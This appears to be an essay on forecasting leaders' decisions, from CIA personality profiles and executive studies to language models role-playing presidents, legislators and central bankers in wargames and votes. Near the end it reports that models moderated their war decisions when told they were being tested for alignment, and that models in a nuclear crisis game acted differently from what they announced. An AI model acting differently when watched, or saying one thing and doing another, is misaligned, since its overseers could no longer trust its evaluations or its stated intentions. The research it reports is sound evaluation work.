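The CIA's best-known profiles relied on judgement rather than counting. In August 1978 President Carter asked the agency to help him understand Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, before he met them at Camp David. Post (1979) describes his profiling unit's response in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit*. The unit had already questioned American officials who knew Sadat, because diplomats' reports tend to leave out how a person thinks and bargains. Few Americans knew Begin, so the profilers read his memoirs, in which he argues with his Russian jailers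 about details of Soviet law.

Carter received a paper on Begin, one on Sadat, and a third comparing them. The profilers thought Begin was becoming more rigid and Sadat more preoccupied with his place in history, which they called his "Nobel Prize complex". They based their view of Sadat partly on how much more often he was saying "I". Sadat hated detail, while Begin objected to any imprecise phrase. After thirteen days with both men, Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the papers.

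Carter was praising how accurately the portraits described the leaders, but an accurate description can still be a poor guide to what a leader will do. The unit's April 1977 study of Sadat predicted that he would make tactical concessions if he believed he would achieve his larger goals. It also noted that he often overrode his advisers to make bold moves. Seven months later he flew to Jerusalem to address the Israeli parliament, and he later made large concessions at Camp David. The study didn't predict any particular act or date, but it described his character correctly.

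The record on Begin is weaker. Post recalls that the unit's 1977 study left open whether Begin, who had spent his life in opposition, could compromise. Another profile from that July, reprinted in the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), predicted that he would keep the West Bank and Gaza and perhaps make minor concessions in the Sinai. He did keep the West Bank and Gaza, but he agreed to return all of the Sinai and to let parliament vote on removing the settlements there. According to the booklet's historical essay, analysts expected the summit to produce no agreement, only statements each leader could use to vindicate himself.

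An analyst who knew nothing about either leader's personality might have done about as well. According to a 1977 intelligence estimate, Sadat needed progress in the negotiations because Egypt's economy was in trouble and its army was restless. Begin's voters put little pressure on him to return with an agreement. Post accepts that most decisions have several causes, and argues that leaders are most strongly driven to act when their psychological and political needs coincide. Sadat's needs did coincide, so it is hard to tell how much the profile added.

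The profiles were probably more useful as advice on how to negotiate. One senior official had thought the two men were so different that they should never be in the same room, and Carter bargained mostly with each separately. According to Egypt Independent, Carter said in 2013 that the intelligence documents had convinced him that American expectations were too low and had strengthened his resolve to seek a full treaty. Analysts may therefore have helped bring about a settlement they did not expect.

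A vague profile is also hard to prove wrong. Post jokes about a profile of René Barrientos, Bolivia's president, which concluded that he would probably "burn himself out before his time". Soon after the profile appeared, Barrientos flew his helicopter into a power line and died. The prediction would have fitted a scandal, a coup or a breakdown equally well.

### Saddam Hussein in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and that November the United Nations authorised force unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January. In *Explaining Saddam*, a statement to a congressional committee that December, Post (1990) made a forecast before anyone knew the outcome. Post described Saddam Hussein as a calculating man who put survival first and had reversed course before when a policy failed, and rejected the popular idea that he was a madman. Post predicted that Saddam would leave Kuwait only if he faced a convincing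 threat to his power and reputation and could withdraw with both intact.

Saddam kept his troops in Kuwait after the coalition began bombing on 17 January, and withdrew them only after the ground attack in late February. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because the American government had refused to offer him a face-saving way out. A withdrawal in December would also have fitted the forecast. The forecast was useful advice about what to threaten and what to offer, but it gave no probability that he would withdraw.

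One part of the statement was easier to check. Post thought the message that the coalition would fight had "almost certainly" got through to Saddam. But Post and Baram (2002) concluded in *Saddam is Iraq* that even a January 1991 meeting between the American secretary of state and Iraq's foreign minister had failed to convince him that an all-out war was coming.

Post and Baram also explain why Saddam did not withdraw from Kuwait. He may have thought President Bush was bluffing, and Palestinian acclaim may have made him overconfident. He had tied Kuwait so publicly to the Palestinian cause that he could not leave without dishonour, and he expected the Americans to stop fighting once they suffered heavy casualties. These reasons are plausible, but Post and Baram chose them knowing that he had stayed. The 1990 profile described him as both a pragmatist and a glory-seeker with frightened advisers,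 so it could have explained either decision.

Both documents warned that a cornered Saddam might use every weapon he had in a last stand. In 1991, the missiles he fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried no chemical warheads. In December 2003, months after his government fell, American soldiers found him hiding in a hole, and he surrendered without a fight. Shaw (2003) used Saddam's remarks from the 1990 crisis to assess whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might use them or pass them on. Inspectors found no stockpiles. A leader's language is poor evidence of whether he has such weapons, though it may show what he wants others to believe about them.

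### Chief executives

Companies publish a great deal about the people who run them, and researchers can compare hundreds of chief executives making similar decisions. In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) studied 111 heads of American computer companies. Without using personality tests, they inferred narcissism from the size of an executive's photograph in the annual report, mentions in press releases, the use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and pay compared with the next-best-paid executive. The more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions and changed strategy more. Their companies' results swung more widely but were no better or worse on average.

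Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used chief executives' personal investments to judge whether they were overconfident. They classed an executive as overconfident if he or she still held options on the company's shares long after a prudent person would have cashed them in. The overconfident executives' odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than the others'. If an ordinary chief executive has a 10% chance of buying a company in a given year, an overconfident one has a chance of about 15%, so the best forecast for either is still that no acquisition will happen.

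Differences between chief executives explain only a modest share of the differences between companies. Lieberson and O'Connor (1972) followed 167 large companies over twenty years and attributed about 15% of the variation in profit margins to changes of leader, much less than to the industry and the company. Later estimates are often higher. These estimates cover every difference between leaders, including luck during their tenures, so narcissism alone must account for less.

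A leader may not be the cause of a change in a company's strategy. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) looked at companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired, and found no unusual changes in policy afterwards. They suggest that when a company gets a new chief executive and a new strategy together, the board may have wanted both. This matters less for forecasting decisions than for explaining them. If boards that want acquisitions hire chief executives who tend to make them, an outsider can still learn something about the company's plans from the person hired.

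### Five days at OpenAI

These studies concern habits that show up over years. In a crisis, forecasters have to predict a single decision, often by the next morning. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how quickly a leader's profile can become useless. A six-member non-profit board controlled the company, which makes ChatGPT. The board included the chief executive, Sam Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. In the table, an informed outsider is someone who knew all this and had read the news up to the previous day.

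| Day | Decision | Could an informed outsider have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman | No. The complaints about Altman were private |
| Friday evening | Brockman resigned | Yes, once Altman had gone. They had founded the company together |
| Saturday 18 | Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return, and the directors entered talks | The pressure, yes. The talks, partly |
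| Sunday 19 | The directors refused to reinstate him and hired Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch | The refusal, partly. Shear, no |
| Sunday night | Microsoft announced that it would employ Altman and Brockman | Partly. It depended on OpenAI's technology and had to protect its investment |
| Monday 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned | Mostly, though perhaps not the numbers |
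| Monday 20 | Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter | No |
| Tuesday 21 | The directors agreed to Altman's return under a new board | Yes, by then. Its membership, no |

These ratings come from hindsight, which makes the foreseeable decisions look easier than they were.

The dismissal was nearly impossible to predict from outside. Large companies force out only a few per cent of their chief executives each year, so the chance of a dismissal at any one company in a given week is below 0.1%. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of dishonesty. Anyone who had seen it would have put the chance much higher, whatever they thought of the directors' personalities.

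Predicting the employees' reaction required no secret information. Many were loyal to Altman, and they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Yet the directors, who knew far more than any outsider, did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, according to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale. They had the private information needed to predict the dismissal, but they misjudged the incentives behind the decisions that followed.

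Advisers and bargaining also made the decisions harder to predict. The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive on Friday, but by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back, so they replaced her. Each side was also responding to offers that had not existed a day earlier. Sutskever reportedly changed his mind after talks with employees and a tearful appeal from Brockman's wife, at whose wedding he had officiated. He and the other directors had also been under pressure for three days. Nobody knows whether fatigue affected their decisions, but a profile based on interviews with rested people would not capture it.

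Public statements were part of the bargaining. Microsoft's announcement that Altman was joining strengthened his position, though he never started work there. The employees' threat worked without anyone having to carry it out. A program scoring that weekend's statements would have recorded rewards and threats without showing which ones the speakers meant. Post and Baram describe the same difficulty with Saddam, whose defiant language was often meant for Iraqis and other Arabs and did not necessarily indicate what he would do.

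### The person and the position

The OpenAI crisis partly supports the view that a leader's position and incentives explain most choices. Almost anyone running Microsoft would have tried to keep Altman's team from going to a competitor. Most of Armstrong's Panalba boards fought a ban on a dangerous drug, though hardly anyone chose to do so when deciding as an individual. On this view, a forecaster should study the job's incentives and spend little time on the person who holds it.

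Situations may not predict behaviour much better than traits do, although Mischel's figure of 0.3 for traits is often used to argue that situations are powerful. Funder and Ozer (1983) converted the results of famous experiments on situational pressure, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, into correlations and got about 0.4. Traits also predict a person's average behaviour over many occasions better than they predict any single act. A profile of an acquisitive chief executive may therefore be a fair guide to their behaviour over the next ten years but a poor guide to what they will do on a particular day.

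Deaths from natural causes or accidents provide a cleaner test, because they change the leader without otherwise changing the situation. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined 57 such deaths of national leaders in office. Economic growth changed noticeably afterwards in autocracies, but not in democracies. Who holds the office thus seems to matter more where fewer people can stop them. The same reasoning applies to decisions to invade or negotiate, although these are very different from economic growth.

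A leader's beliefs and personality also matter more when the situation leaves more room for choice. In American decisions over Panama, Haiti, the Persian Gulf and Bosnia, the operational codes of the first President Bush and Clinton had more influence when the United States was in a strong position and had no vital interests at stake. Post argues that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures, as at Camp David. A president with only one tolerable option will probably take it whatever her temperament. The data-centre player has two bad options and little guidance from law or precedent, so it would be worth knowing the real president's habits.

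A leader can matter greatly and still be hard to profile. Stein (2009), in *Political learning by doing*, argues that neither the Soviet Union's changing power nor the arrival of a younger generation can explain the turn in its foreign policy after 1985 without Mikhail Gorbachev's own thinking. But she also describes him as an uncommitted thinker who learned from failure by trial and error. Even a perfect profile of his beliefs when he took office would soon have been out of date.

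## Language models playing leaders

An organiser can give a leader's written profile to a language model and ask what the leader would do in a particular crisis, rather than work it out from the profile. The organiser can then repeat the question a thousand times with the details changed. Researchers have compared the models' answers with human players' choices, experts' knowledge of a foreign government, and real votes. Only the comparison with real votes directly tests whether a model makes the choices that the person it is playing would make.

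### Building a character

A persona prompt can be a single sentence. For the data-centre game, it might read, "You are the president of a large country, a former prosecutor who distrusts technology companies." The model then generates text that its training makes likely to follow the prompt, including a decision. Because the prompt contains so little detail, the model fills in most of the character from what its training data contained about presidents, prosecutors and crises.

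Most researchers give the model more information about the people it simulates. *MiniFed* (2024) simulates the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, and gives its simulated participants the backgrounds and personalities of real ones. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) simulates members of the same committee and adds a searchable collection of each member's speeches, testimony and remarks at meetings. For each question, a program finds the past statements closest to it in meaning and pastes a few into the prompt. A question about inflation, for example, comes with the member's own remarks on inflation.

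A model can use earlier rounds of a game only if the organiser's program gives it a record of them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave simulated leaders a record of their opponent's behaviour in which old moves faded but serious betrayals did not. The program also has to collect the moves, work out the new situation and send it to the players. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted a game by Rivera and colleagues in which one model plays eight countries. Each country chooses from a menu of 27 actions every day for 14 simulated days. A language model also writes the daily summary of what happened, so it does some of the adjudication.

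The organiser must also decide whether to have one model write the whole meeting or separate copies play the people in it. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes a simulated debate among members of the Federal Reserve committee, on the reasoning that a group's decision can differ from what its members' separate views would suggest. Green and Armstrong's results with human players support that reasoning, but only if the simulated members influence one another.

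### Against human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same crisis game with 107 national security experts in 21 teams and with simulated teams. In the game, an American aircraft-carrier group meets a mass of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and the players advise the president. They first recommend when to open fire and how to use a new AI-guided weapon. The president then sets the weapon to fire automatically, whatever they recommended. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend a response.

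For each simulated game, one model received the backgrounds of six players, wrote their discussion and stated their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each set-up and compared how often simulated and human teams took each of 21 possible actions. The difference was not statistically significant for 13 of the actions with GPT-3.5 and for eight with GPT-4.

These counts are a weak measure of agreement. If half of 21 human teams choose an action, the true rate among such experts could easily be 20 points higher or lower, so a model can be far from the true rate and still count as a match. In a longer version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues used 214 experts in 48 teams and counted 16 matches for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. A larger sample should expose more differences, so the counts may depend a good deal on which teams played. GPT-3.5, the oldest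 model, matched best in both versions, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for human experts.

The models also reacted differently to the same instructions. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. In the published version, adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became 24 points less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon.

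Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' ages, genders and careers, then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. None of these changes had a significant effect on the decisions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the problem, and the researchers describe their conversations as a "farcical harmony". For anyone simulating a particular leader, the insensitivity to character is a more serious failure than the mismatched actions, because a method that produces the same decision for a pacifist and a sociopath cannot distinguish between two presidents.

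*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with MBA students in the United States. Groups of students represented countries or organisations in simulations of the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, a dispute in the Arctic, and an American wildfire. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. The models received the same briefings and lists. The table shows how often the models chose the same action as the students.

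| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. Agreement was highest on the wildfire, which had only one round, and lowest on the Arctic.

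The 54% figure is hard to judge because Solopova and colleagues compared each choice with that of only one group of students. If two groups of students would agree only half the time, a model could not be expected to do much better. The prompt also asked the model to act as an analyst choosing for every actor, rather than as a particular leader, so the study shows little about how well models play characters.

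The models mostly justified their choices by citing stability, cooperation and risk management, and seldom reasoned about how to beat an adversary. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A reader who judged the simulated governments by their explanations would therefore think them milder than they were.

### A model as Russia

Students and most security experts have never governed anything, so a model's agreement with them does not show whether it resembles a real government. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise in which George Mason University's National Security Institute put that question to people who deal with Russia or study it. In the exercise, held in November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia.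 The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés recognised this mixture of legal claims, deniable pressure and propaganda as Russian practice. The tactics also divided them, because some wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the argument in public.

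Four outside specialists on Russia then reviewed the model's play. They and the attachés found much of it plausible but too rational. The simulated Russia never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. It also never used the coercive private contacts between heads of state that the reviewers associated with Russian crises, or the provocative personal signals they associated with Vladimir Putin.

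The prompt partly explains this. It required the model to weigh each option against Russia's priorities and to apply a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. This put reckless moves at a disadvantage from the start. The prompt also assigned numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest going to Putin's regime, but it contained nothing about his tolerance for risk, what provokes him or how he makes decisions. It described "a coordinated apparatus" acting under him, and the model behaved like one. The list of institutions omitted the GRU, the military intelligence agency behind many of Russia's more aggressive covert operations.

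The weights could change only slightly during play. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. The model therefore increased the pressure in small, regular steps whatever NATO did, while the specialists expected sudden swings between restraint and excess.

Wolfe says the model's training also contributed, because learning from large amounts of written analysis tends to produce measured, consensus-style answers. One game with one prompt cannot separate these causes. The institute could try to separate them by replaying the crisis without the penalty and with a description of Putin's habits. A description may not be enough, since Lamparth and colleagues' simulated players behaved much the same whether they were described as pacifists or sociopaths.

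A more volatile simulated Russia would satisfy the reviewers better but might not be more accurate. They were judging whether the behaviour was plausible, since nobody knows what Russia would do about a Norwegian boarding party. If organisers in 1990 had adjusted a simulated Saddam Hussein until it matched the popular view of him as a madman, they would have learned only what people already believed. A model that reproduces specialists' opinions is useful if those opinions are good, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

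Factual errors were easier to spot. The model offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also cited a 1974 maritime convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones.

### Against real votes

Parliaments and central banks publish many of their members' votes, so researchers can compare a simulated member's votes with the real member's. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier had models play 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. The most successful persona prompts gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties). The model also read the speeches that the groups' representatives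 made before the vote, with the names removed and the order shuffled. It then voted for or against, or abstained.

About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a forecaster could be right that often by always predicting "for". Kreutner and colleagues therefore used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also reflects how well the forecaster identifies votes against and abstentions. Always predicting "for" scores 0.666. The best model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 0.793, which is 38% of the way from 0.666 to a perfect score.

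A smaller version of Llama scored 0.681 when it received only a member's name, 0.722 when it also received the national party, and 0.728 when it received everything else as well. Because the party accounted for most of the improvement, the obvious baseline is to assume that members vote with their party or group, but the main results do not include this comparison. It would be easy to make by reading each group's speech with the group's name left on and predicting that all its members will vote accordingly. The researchers hid the names so as not to give away the groups' positions, so the model had to infer each group's position, which an ordinary observer could have read in the labeled speeches. It inferred a group's majority position correctly 86% of the time.

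The simulated members, played by models with no careers at stake, almost never abstained. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that real members sometimes abstain because their national party controls their chances of re-election while their European group controls their advancement in Parliament.

Helm and Dassori ran a more demanding test that compared the simulation with several simple rules. They used GPT-4o mini to play 17 of the 19 people who sat on the Federal Reserve committee in 2026, and scored its forecasts of 32 interest-rate decisions from 2022 to 2025. Because the personas were of the 2026 members, fewer contributed to the earlier forecasts, and no forecast used all 17. Before each decision, the simulated members received the current inflation rate, unemployment rate and interest rate, and answered 30 questions about monetary policy. A program scored how strongly each answer favoured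 raising or cutting rates and averaged the scores. A statistical rule fitted to earlier meetings turned that average into a forecast of a rise, a cut or no change.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous meeting's decision | 78% |
| Simulated members, only those with a vote | 72% |
| Simulated members, with or without a vote | 69% |
| Members' past statements, scored without a persona | 56% |
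| Simulated members, asked directly how they would vote | 53% |
| Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting rates | 53% |
| Statistical model using the same economic figures | 50% |
| Always predict no change | 47% |

The simulated members did better than most of the alternatives but worse than the simplest one, which was to predict that the committee would repeat its last decision. That method always fails when the committee changes course, though, and those meetings matter most to observers. The simulation was right at two of the seven meetings where the committee changed course, but it never correctly forecast a cut. It was right at 22 meetings in all, so it must have been wrong at five of the 25 where the committee repeated its last decision.

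Helm and Dassori's simulated members were a much better guide when they answered general questions than when they were asked for a decision. Their direct votes were right only 53% of the time because they mostly voted for no change, but their general answers showed which way they were leaning. The average of those answers tended to move about nine months ahead of the interest rate. An organiser might therefore learn more by asking a simulated president about the company, the law and the danger than by asking whether to sign the order. The organiser would then need past decisions to learn how such answers translate into choices. A central bank makes eight decisions a year, but there may be no past cases of a president seizing a data centre.

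These personas also show that it is easier to imitate how someone talks than how they decide. A program correctly identified which of the 17 simulated members had written a given answer 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and it had trouble telling the simulated members' sentences from the real members' own. People could easily assume that because the personas sound right, their votes will be right too.

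Research on "digital twins" of ordinary people supports the same conclusion. Kreutner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated versions of people from long interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to a large survey of social attitudes about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tests a model that reads an interview and then answers decision questions as the interviewee. It concludes that interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules by which they decide. Psychological profiles have the same limitation, and foreign leaders rarely give candid hour-long interviews.

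### When the model already knows the answer

A model's score at predicting past decisions is meaningless if it learned the outcomes in training. Green could exclude the forecasts of anyone who recognised a disguised conflict, but a model may use training data about an event without mentioning it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran with a model playing France. The model invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of how the game had gone up to then. This decision would pass a check against history, even though the model was apparently repeating the historical record instead of responding to the game.

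The usual safeguard is to score only decisions made after the model's training data ends. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its stated cut-off comes before January 2024, when the first of their 47 votes took place. If the developer's date is right, the model could not have memorised most of the results, although its training data could have included earlier votes on similar proposals. Their study is therefore the best evidence that a persona prompt can help predict new decisions by officeholders.

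The Federal Reserve results look weaker after the same check. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in late 2023, so it may include the outcomes of roughly half the 32 meetings. On the later meetings alone, the model's forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting no change. Memory may not explain the earlier success, since the early meetings included a long series of rate rises, which the method detected easily, while the later ones included the cuts it kept missing. Either way, the headline figure of 69% is not a reliable estimate of the method's accuracy on future decisions.

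The documents used to build a persona can also reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its meetings about five years late. When Helm and Dassori filed the transcripts under the meeting date instead of the publication date, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%, because the simulated members could read remarks that were still secret at the time. They used the publication dates for their main results.

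*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each persona contained biographical details, facts about the member's district, the bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best, what voters wanted and what party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other members saw those votes before casting their own. With GPT-4o mini, this method predicted votes more accurately than five systems trained for the purpose.

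The votes came from Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023, so the models' training data could have included many of them, a possibility Li and colleagues raise. The biographies came from Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2024, which could describe things members did after some of the votes. None of the five rival systems simply predicted that members would vote with their party, a rule that works well in a House this divided. The result shows that a language model can compete with more elaborate software, but not how much its accuracy depended on information from after the votes, or how much the persona added to the party label.

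Simulated foreign policy decisions are even harder to check. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that leaders' real preferences are partly secret and that governments deliberately mislead one another, so researchers may disagree even about what a leader decided. The famous crises with well-documented decisions also appear most often in training data.

### The model behind the character

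In Payne's nuclear crisis game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each simulated leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

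The three models led their countries in different ways. Claude did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic at every level and deliberately started an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its escalation typically peaked at threats of a strategic nuclear strike rather than at nuclear posturing.

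Payne also gave the leaders profiles, one of them tolerant of risk, so some of the differences may come from the roles. But older models showed similar styles in an earlier tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, where they played an abstract game of cooperation and betrayal with no presidents to imitate. Gemini played ruthlessly and OpenAI's models played cooperatively. If replacing one model with another changes how the same country behaves, an organiser cannot attribute the behaviour to the leader.

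None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 7% of moves. Real leaders do make concessions, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulation whose players never concede could not have predicted that decision.

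The game also shows that orderly reasoning can mislead. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign on a turn it expected to be one of the last, and described the campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. A random accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out war. Wolfe's reviewers complained that simulated Russia reasoned and acted too calmly, whereas Payne's players could sound like careful officials while doing things that hardly any official has dared to do.

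League and Dawson doubt that the models themselves are the source of such escalation. In their own game, two simulated nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The powers used nuclear weapons only after the analysts gave one of them the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. However, the analysts ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson accept that they cannot tell which difference between the games mattered. Either explanation counts against using such games for forecasting, because the behaviour would come from the model or the rules of the game, not from the leader.

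Small technical choices also affect how aggressively a model plays a leader. Elbaum and Panter ran their eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model, and varied its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Leaving it at 1 but asking the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter present this as good news for officials who want cautious advice, but it is a problem for forecasters, who need the model to be as aggressive as the real leader would be. If they don't know how aggressive that is, they have no way to choose the settings.

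Even a remark about the purpose of the exercise can change a model's decision. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as the leader of a country and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are the most recent in any of these studies. Each model judged 32 versions of the situation ten times each. The versions differed in whether the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were high or low. The models then repeated the task with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

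That sentence lowered the average willingness from about 21 to 7, with a drop in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero. The sentence also changed the models' apparent reasons. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 models with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, as the weight they gave to civilian lives showed no clear overall increase.

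This undermines even the modest hope that a simulation might misjudge how likely a leader is to act but still show correctly how the leader's choices change with conditions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether better odds of success would make a president more likely to attack. The simulated president would react strongly under one prompt and much less under another, with the same facts about the war. Chupilkin's leader had no name or history, and the effect might be weaker for a more detailed character. But even without such a character, the models' choices showed strong, consistent priorities that the prompt had not supplied.

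Kreutner and colleagues found signs that some characters are easier for a model to play than others. With no persona, the larger Llama voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, much like the centre-left and liberal groups. Its simulations of members of those groups were the most accurate, and its simulations of far-left and far-right members were the least. When the researchers replaced the real speeches with invented ones that took the opposite side, simulated centrists mostly kept their votes, but simulated members of the groups at either edge often switched. The model seems to have kept most firmly to the positions it would have taken without a persona. This is a serious weakness for predicting foreign adversaries, whose views are likely to be far from the model's defaults.

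More runs of one model would only repeat its biases, so League and Dawson recommend varying the model, its version and the prompt, and comparing the results with something outside the model. Agreement among several models would be only mildly reassuring, because they may share some errors. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another slightly more than with people.

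### Virtual leaders at the CIA

The report in The Star on the CIA's virtual foreign leaders contained no accuracy figures. The agency's secret intelligence might make these characters better informed than any that academics can build, especially if it covers intentions that leaders leave out of their public speeches. But adding this information does not remove the language model's own tendencies.

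Snow Globe is a system for playing open-ended wargames with language models. In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that the CIA helped to found, built it and has used it in joint research with the agency. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made personas of historical foreign leaders from public information about their politics, leadership style and ways of deciding, using sources such as Wikipedia. The team found that adding personas could significantly change the course of a game, but the paper does not report whether the changes made the games more like history.

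The team noticed that Mistral 7B often steered towards diplomatic negotiation even when this did not suit the persona, while the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Brennan and colleagues also found that larger models often capture a character's nuances better. In an April 2025 game, six people worked with GPT-4o assistants that had temperaments such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician, and the assistants gave distinct kinds of advice. This is more encouraging than the finding by Lamparth and colleagues that simulated pacifists and sociopaths behaved alike, though it is easier to play an adviser who lists military options on request than a president who chooses among them.

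Everyone who answered the survey after that game agreed that their AI assistant "seemed accurate". The survey was a reasonable way to learn what players thought of the assistants, since the game was about working with them. A similar survey would be a poor way to assess a virtual president, because a fluent answer that confirms what an analyst already believes will seem accurate whether or not it is.

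In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises, which could allow large-scale scoring. But many of the outcomes will be in the models' training data, so a high score might only reflect that data. A better test would be to ask the virtual leaders about decisions that real leaders have yet to make, record the answers, and later compare them with what the real leaders did. The comparison should include forecasts by analysts who had the same information but no chatbot, and predictions from a simple rule such as "the leader will do what he did last time".

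The CIA may already keep such a record in secret. Pozniak and Sania note that governments have reasons to conceal how they use and test these systems, and that the companies supplying them have commercial reasons to say little. They screened 79,954 publications for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy and found 12 relevant papers.

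## Exercises about the race to advanced AI

In exercises about AI itself, people still play most of the leaders. Three programmes have published accounts of exercises in which presidents, ministers or company heads decide what to do as AI approaches or passes human ability. Intelligence Rising grew out of work by researchers in Cambridge and Oxford. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, runs an exercise based on its AI 2027 scenario. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

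Most of the decisions in these exercises have no real counterpart yet, so nobody can score them as Green scored his role-plays. But real governments and companies have since faced some of the choices that players faced in Intelligence Rising, and its organisers have described what the players did.

### How the three programmes work

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Day After AGI |
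|---|---|---|---|
| Players act as | Two governments and two technology companies | The US president, China, the head of an AI company, the AI itself and others | Members of a US cabinet-level committee |
| Players | Usually 8–12 | 8–14 | 10–16 |
| Length | About 4½ hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
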